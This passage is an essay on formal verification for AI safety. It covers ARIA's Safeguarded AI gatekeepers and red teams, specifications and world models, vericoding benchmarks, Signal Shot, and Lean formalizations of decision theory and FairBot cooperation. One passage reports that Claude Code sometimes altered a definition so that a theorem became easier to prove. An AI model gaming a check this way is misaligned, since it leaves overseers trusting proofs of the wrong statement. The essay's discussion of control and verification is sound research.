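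Parts of the world model can also be proved. The 1-degree limit could be proved from a more detailed model that includes the heater's power and the amount of air in the room. At level 4 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models, engineers prove that a simple model allows everything the laws of physics allow. But each such proof replaces one assumption with another, such as a value for the heater's power, which somebody eventually has to measure.

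Models of human organisations depend even more on what people know from experience. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the web page of a British government programme, describes a team that interviewed more than 80 professionals to help model the supply of medicines. The interviewees could all have been strangers to the team, but it had no kernel to check whether their answers were right. The team could look for agreement between people who had not consulted each other, as the Busy Beaver Challenge did with its programs, but people in the same industry may share a mistaken belief.

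A crowd could look for behaviour that satisfies the specification but shouldn't. For example, Lean can confirm that a controller that never turns on meets the heater's specification. A person would immediately see that the specification shouldn't allow a freezing room, which Lean can't check. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help by finding cases where two proposed specifications disagree, and people would then choose between them.

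| Component | Pieces a kernel can check | Judgements for people |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Whether a simple model allows everything a detailed one does | Whether the detailed model fits the real system |
| Specification | Whether a described behaviour satisfies it | Whether that behaviour is acceptable |
| Verifier | Lemmas, proofs about programs, certificates | How to divide the system and what its parts should promise |

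Proofs looked like the main obstacle in 2024, when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that verifying even simple properties of software took highly specialised labour. AI agents can now do much of that work, so the tasks that strangers could most safely take on are also the easiest to give to a machine. Knowledge of the real system and careful reading of the specification remain scarce.

### Defining harm

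Critics object that nobody can specify harm in general. People can agree on a dangerous room temperature, but it is harder to agree on what counts as harmful advice from a chatbot, an example Dalrymple and colleagues use themselves. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute might track harm well in ordinary use and then fail once a powerful system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). Learning the specification from examples of human preferences is also difficult, because even unlimited data can fit several different sets of preferences.

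The proponents offer several ways around this. Engineers could require a system to satisfy many candidate specifications at once. They could choose a specification stricter than necessary, such as one forbidding the system from having any incentive to influence the outside world. They could also define safety for the whole system, because "the car must not hit anyone" is much easier to formalize than the correct output of the car's vision software.

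Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal target. This is their least convincing answer, because a red team can reject plainly dangerous advice without a definition of harm. A guarantee needs a definition that gives the right answer even in cases nobody has thought of, so a gap in the definition does more damage.

Even a precise specification involves a choice about how much risk to accept and who bears it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, Ammann asks how the people affected could deliberate about this choice and how to combine their preferences. Many members of the public could take part, but they would be contributing views, which a machine can't check the way it checks a proof.

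### Models of people and biology

Another objection is that people, economies and living things are too complicated to model. The proponents accept that it may be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both readable and highly accurate. They therefore propose a model that lists things a person might do, without predicting which one the person will choose. The verifier then has to show that the system stays safe whichever one the person chooses.

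Allowing for every possible human action works well for the heater as long as people can only open windows in winter, because cold air never breaks the two rules. If somebody might bring in a second heater of unknown power, no switch-off temperature is safe, so no proof is possible. A chatbot has the same problem. In a model where users might do anything after reading a message, any message could be followed by harm, so only a silent chatbot would pass. The approach is therefore practical mainly where people can affect the outcome in a few limited ways.

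Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, more ambitiously, that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require that accurate world models be possible. But such a system needs to predict the results of only one plan, which it has chosen because it is predictable, while a guarantee has to cover every output the verifier might approve. The system's knowledge might also be stored in a form that no person can audit.

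The best reply from proponents of guaranteed-safe AI is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down. That is a good reason to build models and let outsiders challenge them, but it doesn't make the resulting guarantees any stronger.

Two of their examples show how much the choice of specification matters in biology. In one, a system will not make any DNA sequence that could be used to produce a pathogen or a toxin, which requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. In the other, a DNA synthesizer provably cannot make certain pathogens. A programmer could prove the second property with a list of forbidden sequences and a rule for matching them, and any competent stranger could help. The proof would not cover a new pathogen, or a listed one altered enough to escape the matching rule.

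### The size of neural networks

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI say it doesn't require a proof about everything a large language model might do, and such a proof seems far out of reach. In their framework, a verifier checks each output before anybody acts on it, so it doesn't matter how the system produced it. People who accept Lean proofs from AI agents already work this way.

This answer works for fixed outputs, such as a program or a construction plan, but not for a neural network that steers a car many times a second. For that, researchers need either certificates about the network itself or a simpler, more cautious controller that can take over when the network's output is unsafe.

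Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, would go further and stop deploying the most powerful networks directly. Developers would instead use them to discover algorithms and write those algorithms as ordinary programs with proofs. He points out that cats can't write down any of what they know, while people can write down some, and he conjectures that this share keeps growing with intelligence. Perception is an awkward case for this conjecture, since people recognise faces easily but can't write a program that explains how.

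### Falling back on ordinary software

These replies all work best for narrow systems, and since 2024 much of the practical effort has gone into ordinary software, which avoids most of the difficulties. The world model is mainly the rules of a programming language and assumptions about what an attacker can do. The specification often comes from a published standard. People can also divide a program into functions and verify them separately.

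Dalrymple and colleagues planned for some of this in 2024 by listing easier early targets, such as machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. They hoped these would be useful in themselves and encourage further work.

AI has also made software security more urgent. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA, the agency behind the British programme, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. ARIA argues that attackers succeed by making code behave in ways its designers did not intend. If engineers could specify every permitted behaviour and prove that the code stays within it, attackers would have no unintended behaviour to exploit.

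According to ARIA, attacks of this kind account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cybercrime. The rest involves deception, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and other routes that a proof about code doesn't cover. Verifying a messaging app also doesn't show whether an AI system has good aims. It only leaves a hostile system, or a hostile person using one, with less to break into. This is a much smaller promise than the original one of guaranteed-safe AI, but it is more believable.

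### Writing programs from specifications

Tegmark uses the word "vericoding" for having an AI system write both a program and a proof that the program meets a person's specification. In 2025, he and his colleagues measured how well language models could do this, using a benchmark of 12,504 specifications. Some were for Lean, some were for Dafny, the verification language that one Busy Beaver contributor had used, and others were for Verus, which adds specifications and proofs to the programming language Rust.

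| Language | Specifications | Solved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Rust with Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The percentages aren't comparable across languages, because the sets of tasks differ and Dafny finds many proof steps automatically. According to the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods*, adding an English description of each program made no notable difference. Models did better when they only had to verify an existing Dafny program, and their success rate on that task rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

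These results belong to an earlier generation of models. Mathematical results from 2026 are not a direct substitute because, as Lummis (2026) points out in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, methods that produce proofs in mathematics can't be applied directly to software. Finished projects are a better guide. In June 2026 the Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, described an AI-assisted proof about the borrow checker of the programming language Move, the part that controls how programs share data. The proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. If the estimate is right, the work went four or five times faster with AI.

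Microsoft has applied the method to code that people run. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports complete proofs for two cryptographic components in test versions of Windows. Agents wrote the proofs, and people reviewed the main properties and the formal versions of the published standards. For comparison, an earlier team spent about 27 person-years verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, which is fewer than two lines per person per working day.

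A high success rate is still little evidence that the specifications are good. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Most people would spot this omission, but similar ones are harder to notice in specifications for code that few people understand.

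### Signal Shot

The project that looks most like an open mathematical collaboration is Signal Shot, which aims to verify the messaging app Signal's protocol and its Rust code in Lean. Signal, the Lean FRO and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation run it. Bhargavan (2026), whose company co-hosted the workshop in Paris where they announced the project in April 2026, writes in *Software Verification in Lean* that they presented it as a challenge to the community.

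The organisers have borrowed most of their methods from mathematics. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) describes a blueprint, a list of open tasks on GitHub and a channel on the Lean chat forum. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean. A public map shows which functions have a translation, a specification and a proof, and lists every `sorry` and axiom that readers must still take on trust.

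One function used in Signal's cryptography shows why this work divides well. The cryptography uses arithmetic on very large numbers, where only the remainder after division by a fixed prime matters. The code stores each number in five pieces, and the function makes these pieces smaller without changing the remainder. The same method works with a small prime such as 97. Dividing 100 by 97 leaves a remainder of 3, so 100a + b has the same remainder as 3a + b. For example, 542 becomes 3 × 5 + 42 = 57. Any number below 10,000 becomes at most 396.

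The specification requires the output to have the same remainder as the input and to be suitably small. Both conditions are necessary, because a function that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the first and one that always returned 0 would satisfy the second. A stranger could read this specification in a minute and prove that the function meets it without knowing anything about messaging.

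Later stages will be harder to share. Contributors also have to describe the messaging protocol and its attackers formally, connect this description to the verified functions, and show that the parts remain secure together. If the description left out an attacker who steals a phone, for instance, users would still be exposed even if every proof were correct.

In Tegmark's slides, people write the specifications, agents can write the proofs and Lean checks them. People then review the proofs for readability, speed and ease of maintenance, so the project needs reviewers for much the same reasons as Mathlib. However, the slides also invite the public to "help us fill out specs and proofs". Lean protects the organisers from a stranger's bad proof but not from a bad specification. Someone who wrote a specification from the code might describe a bug as the intended behaviour. Microsoft reduced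 this risk by starting from published standards.

So far, there is clearer evidence that outsiders are invited to contribute than that many have done so. The slides name 16 collaborators, most of them specialists at universities and companies such as Google and Microsoft, and give no count of contributions from anyone else. Runtime Verification, a commercial software verification company, says in *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* that it plans to take part. According to Reservoir, the Lean project for Signal's arithmetic code publishes instructions for contributors and accepts pseudonyms. A sister project verifies the same code with Verus, and Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying* shows its progress publicly.

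### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest organised effort in the field is Safeguarded AI, to which ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has committed £59 million. David Dalrymple originally directed the programme. The first plan, from early 2024, was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI system act only when its output came with a proof of safety. Dalrymple hoped that demonstrations in areas such as energy networks would persuade governments to require gatekeepers everywhere.

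In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the plan. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models were improving so quickly that training them specially for this work had lost much of its value. He suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. ARIA later also dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It said AI progress had disproved its assumption that high-risk models might not become openly available.

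Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published the second version of the programme's thesis in May 2026. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to build open-source tools that let "fleets of AI agents" produce verified code, designs and scientific models. Like Prove2Me, these tools should let many agents work on proofs in parallel. They would store proofs as structured data in a database instead of as text files, and the database would accept a theorem only with a valid proof.

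Ammann sees the division of labour that the heater example suggests. As agents take over the proofs, people's trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the money pays for tools that help people write and audit them, perhaps by pointing out unusual cases or hidden assumptions. If the tools work, a small human team could direct a much larger group of agents. This leaves less room for volunteers than the Equational Theories Project had, although outsiders will be free to use and extend most of the tools.

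ARIA has chosen its contributors by competition. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory teams, mostly from universities, and a few independent researchers. The May 2026 call offered £20 million for three to six "Blue Teams", which will build and verify security software, and one Red Team, which will attack it. A typical Blue Team has two to four people, so the call would fund roughly 6 to 24 builders. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives the award as £2.5–3.5 million per team.

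The teams will work in eight-week cycles. They will spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the Red Team will attack it for a week, and everyone will then review the results and choose a new target. ARIA had planned to start on 1 September 2026. In November, it was still promising on its updated programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, to announce the winners of the first call in the coming months, and it was accepting further proposals from Blue Teams. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann's list of open questions includes how to maintain the tools after that, including how to build a community of contributors.

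The wider field is small too. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* estimates that 10 to 100 people work on it full time. The field's mailing list, *guaranteed-safe-ai*, mainly carries seminar invitations, newsletters and announcements, and a newcomer would not find a list of open tasks there. In July 2025 members discussed contributing to a list of open problems, which would be a first step towards a list of tasks.

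ARIA included a Red Team because, as its call acknowledges, a specification and a list of possible attacks may each be incomplete. Strangers could do this job too, because the organisers can test any claimed attack on a verified component by running it on a copy. A successful attack would also show that one of the organisers' assumptions was wrong, which Lean could not have detected.

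## Decision theory and agent foundations: which parts can be stated as theorems

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of rational agency, including decision theory for agents that others can predict or copy, such as computer programs. It requires no measurements or interviews, so it looks better suited to a proof assistant than most AI safety research. But outside contributors can't prove a theorem until someone has stated it, and researchers still disagree about many of the definitions needed to do that.

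### One utility theorem, formalized twice

The best-known theorem in decision theory has had an agreed statement for decades. It goes back to a 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and it concerns lotteries, options that give each outcome with a known probability. It assumes the following about a person's preferences between any lotteries p, q and r:

- Rationality: the person can compare any two lotteries, and if p is at least as good as q and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
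- Continuity: if p is at least as good as q and q is at least as good as r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
- Independence: p is at least as good as q exactly when a mixture of p with r is at least as good as the same mixture of q with r.

It follows that one can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The proof assigns 1 to the best outcome, a car, and 0 to the worst, nothing. If a bicycle is as good as a 70% chance of a car and a 30% chance of nothing, the bicycle gets 0.7. Continuity guarantees that such a percentage exists. Independence lets one swap each prize in a lottery for the matching gamble between the car and nothing, so only the overall chance of the car matters.

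In *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018) proved the theorem in Isabelle, using almost 2,400 lines and more than 120 lemmas. According to their *Towards Formal Foundations for Game Theory*, most authors assume continuity and independence from the outset, but Parsert and Kaliszyk introduced each assumption only where a proof needed it. They found that some intermediate results hold without all of the assumptions.

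In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) worked alone and used Lean to formalize the theorem again, with a different continuity axiom. Suppose p is at least as good as q, q is at least as good as r, and p is strictly better than r. Under Li's axiom, some mixture of p and r is then strictly better than q, and another is strictly worse.

The axiom conflicts with independence when q is the same lottery as p. Suppose someone prefers a car to a bicycle, and p and q are both the car. The axiom then requires some gamble between the car and the bicycle to be strictly better than the car. But Li also proves from independence that the car is strictly better than every such gamble. So nobody who satisfies the axioms as printed in the paper can prefer one lottery to another.

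Li's theorem is still true, but as printed it applies only to an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries, and a kernel does not check for that. A small repair is to apply the axiom only when q is strictly between p and r. Li presents the strict version as more precise about boundary cases, but the mistake is in those cases. The paper's worked example uses a lottery strictly in between. A placeholder function in the code, meant to compute a person's utilities, returns 0 for every outcome, which happens to be correct for the only kind of agent the printed axioms allow.

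### Game theory and economics

Game theory also has many settled definitions, but Lean users were slow to formalize them. In *lunatic at large's shortform*, the LessWrong user lunatic at large found game theory almost completely absent from Mathlib, with only scattered attempts elsewhere. More has appeared since, including a proof in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, a choice of possibly random strategies where no player gains by changing only their own. The proof starts from a combinatorial theorem by Herbert Scarf and goes through Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

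Another result from 2026 concerns commitment. In a stag hunt, two hunters might get 4 each if they hunt a stag together, while a hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 regardless and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing, so hunting the stag is better for both but riskier. Suppose a program sends a player after the stag only if both players have pledged to go, and after a hare otherwise. Pledging can't hurt, because a player gets 4 if the other also pledges and still gets 3 if not. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* proves a general result of this kind for any number of players and any payoffs ranked in the same order.

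That proof relies on one assumption from outside the mathematics, that a pledge faithfully reflects what the player intends. In practice, most of the difficulty with commitments is in meeting this assumption. The formalization states it in one clearly marked place and includes an example that satisfies it and one that violates it, which shows that the assumption can hold but doesn't always. Li's axioms needed a similar check.

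The nearest working model for an open project in this area is a Lean library for computational economics. *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the library's more than 40,000 lines of code and 1,300 theorems and lemmas about games, auctions, voting and matching. The five researchers, at four universities, designed the definitions for other people to reuse. The definition of a game, for instance, includes only each player's strategies and payoffs. The assumption that the number of strategies is finite appears only in the theorems that need it, so people studying infinite games can use the same definition.

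The library also includes open problems, stated with `sorry`. One is whether indivisible goods can always be divided so that nobody would envy another person's share after the removal of any single item from it. Mathematicians know that such a division always exists for up to three people, at least when the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. For four or more, the question was still open when Bei and colleagues wrote in June. Anyone could submit a proof or a counterexample without first agreeing with the organisers about what "envy" means, because the formal statement defines it. Bei and colleagues hope that outside researchers will write much of the library's future content, but so far this wider collaboration is still mostly a plan.

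Nikhil Garg of Cornell Tech independently started a different library with the same name. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) works through research papers one at a time instead of building up a shared set of concepts, and AI agents write all the Lean. The library has since been renamed *AppliedModelingLib*. According to its Reservoir listing, outsiders can contribute a paper by pointing an AI agent at it and following a published workflow. By June 2026 the library had 11 complete papers, seven of them Garg's own.

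Both libraries depend on economists having agreed on how to define what they study. For example, economists agree on the definition of a Nash equilibrium, even though they may doubt that people really play Nash equilibria.

### AI safety theory in Lean

At least one theorem from AI safety research has had a Lean proof since 2023. It concerns debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a person judges them. Researchers hope people can judge debates about problems too complicated for them to solve. Early theory assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols meant to work with less. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) announced a Lean proof of what he called "a fairly simple theorem". The proof covers the correctness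 of the main protocol (Reservoir, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*). It treats the sources of judgement that the debaters consult as black boxes, so it can't show that people's judgements are sound.

In 2026, *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, an application on the research-funding website Manifund, proposed doing this for much more of the field. The applicant, a mathematician with some experience of Lean, planned to work alone, writing short articles containing only definitions and theorem statements, then translating those statements into Lean by hand, with extra lemmas to test the definitions. AI systems would write most of the proofs, and Comparator would confirm that the proofs established the intended statements. If time allowed, the applicant might also offer bounties for proofs, and could pay strangers without anyone having to referee their work.

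The applicant did not want AI systems to work on the statements after seeing Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier. The possible subjects included quantilizers and logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims.

Quantilizers are an example of what this work could achieve. A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from, say, the best 1% of the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them, instead of always taking the best one. It is at most 100 times as likely as the person to take any given action, so it causes at most 100 times as much harm on average. Lean could easily check a proof of this, but somebody would still have to decide which person to imitate, how to measure harm, and whether 100 times the usual amount is acceptable.

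The applicant acknowledged this problem, writing that theoretical AI safety seems to lack good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and is still in a "pre-formalization stage". For example, nobody has a good mathematical definition of a safe AI system. The application asked for between $7,000 for two months and $30,000 for six, and had attracted no bids by 28 July 2026. The lack of bids is weak evidence against the idea, since a small application can go unfunded for many reasons.

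A second application, Manifund's *Formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp*, proposed a four-month pilot in which AI systems would do theoretical research on the inner workings of neural networks, and every proof would have to pass the Lean kernel. This requirement would help guard against long AI-written derivations that look convincing but are wrong, though it would do less about correct derivations from poor definitions.

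Some people therefore think it is too early to formalize agent foundations. *Agent foundations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the field as neither really mathematics nor really science. A definition of rational agency is supposed to capture something real, whereas a mathematician's axioms don't have to. But it is much harder to say which observation would count against such a definition than against a scientific theory.

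### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969, shows that people can agree on the mathematics and still disagree about what to choose. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Its predictions are right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

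| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Person takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Person takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. Someone who takes only the closed box should expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Someone who takes both should expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. So by this theory, the person should take one box. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

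Under causal decision theory, only the effects of the choice matter. The money is already in place, so the choice cannot change it. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the probability p that the million is there, so the person should take both.

Lean can prove both results:

```lean
def evidentialOne : ℚ := 99/100 * 1000000 + 1/100 * 0
def evidentialTwo : ℚ := 99/100 * 1000 + 1/100 * 1001000

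def causalOne (p : ℚ) : ℚ := p * 1000000 + (1 - p) * 0
def causalTwo (p : ℚ) : ℚ := p * 1001000 + (1 - p) * 1000

theorem one_box_better : evidentialTwo < evidentialOne := by
  norm_num [evidentialOne, evidentialTwo]

theorem two_boxes_better (p : ℚ) : causalTwo p = causalOne p + 1000 := by
  unfold causalOne causalTwo
  ring
```

The theorems don't contradict each other, because they are about different quantities. Philosophers disagree about which quantity a rational person should maximise, and the file contains nothing about that. Lean would accept a definition of "rational" that favoured either one, so volunteers could prove many theorems about both theories without reducing the disagreement.

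People can still disagree about what a theorem shows. Suppose a causal decision theorist hears about the game before the predictor acts, and expects to take both boxes. A binding promise made now to take only one would affect the prediction, so by the theorist's own standard it is worth up to $979,000, the difference between $990,000 and $11,000. Some people think a theory of rational choice shouldn't make its followers pay to escape its advice. Causal decision theorists can accept the arithmetic and reply that the predictor simply rewards irrational people.

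### Two programs that prove they will cooperate

Other questions about predictable agents do have agreed definitions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so two ordinary players who care only about their own scores both defect.

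The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program might try to predict its opponent by running it, but if the opponent does the same, neither finishes. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz and colleagues studied programs that look for proofs instead. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, using the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise.

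When two FairBots meet, each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Both cooperate despite the apparent circularity, because of Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. The theorem is that if Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in Peano arithmetic, then P", it can also prove P.

This is surprising because it seems that Peano arithmetic should be able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every P. But when P is the false statement 0 = 1, "if □P, then P" means that Peano arithmetic never proves 0 = 1, and is therefore consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

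Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. By the way the programs work, Peano arithmetic proves that A is true exactly when □B is, and that B is true exactly when □A is.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of A and a proof of B. So if □(A and B), then □A and □B.
3. By step 1, □A gives B and □B gives A. Peano arithmetic can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if □(A and B), then A and B".
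4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B". Each FairBot's search therefore succeeds, and both cooperate.

The argument works even if two people wrote their FairBots in different programming languages. A program that cooperated only with exact copies of itself would defect against a copy with one extra comment in the code. FairBot cooperates only when Peano arithmetic proves that the other program will cooperate too, so it can't be exploited as long as Peano arithmetic proves nothing false. This FairBot is idealised because it can search through infinitely many proofs. A real program has to stop somewhere, and whether it cooperates may then depend on how long it searches.

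This part of the field suits a proof assistant because people agree on what a proof is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, provability in a fixed theory of arithmetic has a single, clear meaning, unlike necessity or knowledge. Logicians have also formalized much of the background. *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (Maggesi et al., 2021) uses the proof assistant HOL Light to study Gödel–Löb logic, the system of rules for □ that has Löb's theorem as an axiom. The Lean library *Foundation*, listed on Reservoir, covers Gödel's incompleteness theorems and provability logic. Its main developers, Shogo Saito and Mashu Noguchi, invite questions from outsiders. The library also generates "Zoo" diagrams, with arrows supported by Lean proofs, that show which logical systems are stronger than others. These diagrams are much like a small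 version of the Equational Theories Project's results.

### A hypothetical catalogue of agents

A mass collaboration here might, for example, determine how every pair of small agents would act toward each other. Each agent is a short formula for when to cooperate. The formula may use "and", "or", "not" and □ ("it is provable that"), but it may refer to the opponent's actions only inside a □, because the agent has to prove things about those actions.

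Here are four such agents. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. For the second proof, it may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Each row gives one agent's action against the agents along the top.

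| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **DefectBot** | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| **FairBot** | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **PrudentBot** | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

With 1,000 agents there would be 500,500 pairings, including each agent paired with itself. These would make good tasks for strangers, because each is independent of the others, is easy to state, and has an answer that is either right or wrong.

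However, a program could settle all of them. Arbital's *Provability logic* notes that Gödel–Löb logic is decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes and determines whether a formula is a theorem. For agents like these, the procedure works in rounds. In round 0, it counts every claim of the form □P as true. In each later round, it counts □P as true only if P was true in every earlier round. The agents' actions eventually stop changing, and these final actions are the real answers. Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates in round 0, because "DefectBot provably cooperates" counts as true, and defects from round 1 on. Two FairBots cooperate in every round.

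One person could write this program in an afternoon and prove it correct in Lean, perhaps with an AI agent's help. The Equational Theories Project could not rely on such a program, because no algorithm decides every question of the type it studied. Mass collaboration therefore adds little to the part of agent foundations that is easiest to divide among strangers.

Contributors could work on a harder version of the problem by studying agents that stop searching for proofs after a fixed number of steps, or agents that reason from different axioms. They could also study agents that reason about all programs at once, such as one that cooperates with anybody who cooperates with every FairBot. Provability logic becomes undecidable once its formulas can quantify over objects, so contributors might face the same open-ended search as in the Equational Theories Project. AI systems would probably do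 most of the searching, but people could suggest new agents and guess at general patterns.

Even a complete catalogue wouldn't show which agent is best, because the ranking depends on which other agents are playing. If each of the four agents plays one of every kind, including its own, PrudentBot scores 8, FairBot 7, DefectBot 6 and CooperateBot 4. PrudentBot beats FairBot only by exploiting CooperateBot, which some people would object to. Without CooperateBot, the two tie on 5. The catalogue also wouldn't show whether real AI systems resemble short formulas that others can read, or help anyone decide whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

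### What formalizing early exposes

People who want to formalize now can reply that unsettled definitions are a reason to use Lean, because it forces authors to state assumptions they hadn't noticed. They also have a practical reason, because if AI systems can prove almost anything that people manage to state, the main work left is writing the statements. Lunatic at large thought it was already the "last call for formalizing question statements" for anyone who wanted AI to prove theorems in theoretical alignment.

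Garg's library is a good test of the claim about hidden assumptions, because he had inside knowledge of many of the papers. One paper, on ratings on online platforms, includes a theorem that the variance of a product's rating strictly decreases. Lean would not accept the proof without the extra assumption that the chance q of a good review is strictly between 0 and 1. If every buyer likes a product, its reviews don't vary, so the variance is already zero and can't decrease. Garg describes the assumption as implicit in the paper. In another paper, a printed bound appears to lack a factor of 2, but a corrected version, proved in Lean, is still strong enough for the paper's main use of it.

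Formalization exposed hidden assumptions, but they were minor, and the field's definitions were already clear. Garg reports no fatal mistakes in any of the papers. People had reviewed only 10 of the library's 293 formal statements, all 10 from the ratings paper. For the rest, Garg relied on language models to judge whether the Lean matched the original.

Li's utility theorem shows why this matters. A theorem with an excessive assumption is weaker than its author meant, like Karazoupis's faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture, but Lean still accepts it. Early formalization is therefore a good way to find missing assumptions but a poor way to find excessive ones, and a new theory of agency could easily have either.

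Organisers can guard against excessive assumptions by asking strangers for examples as well as proofs. An example might be an agent that satisfies the axioms and still prefers some things to others, or a decision problem in which a proposed definition leads to absurd advice. As with loopholes in a safety specification, Lean can check the example and people can judge whether the advice is absurd. Li's paper includes such a test, on preferences that come from an ordinary utility function, but the printed code checks only independence. Anyone who had tried the same test on continuity, with a person who prefers cars to bicycles, would have found that the proof could not be finished.
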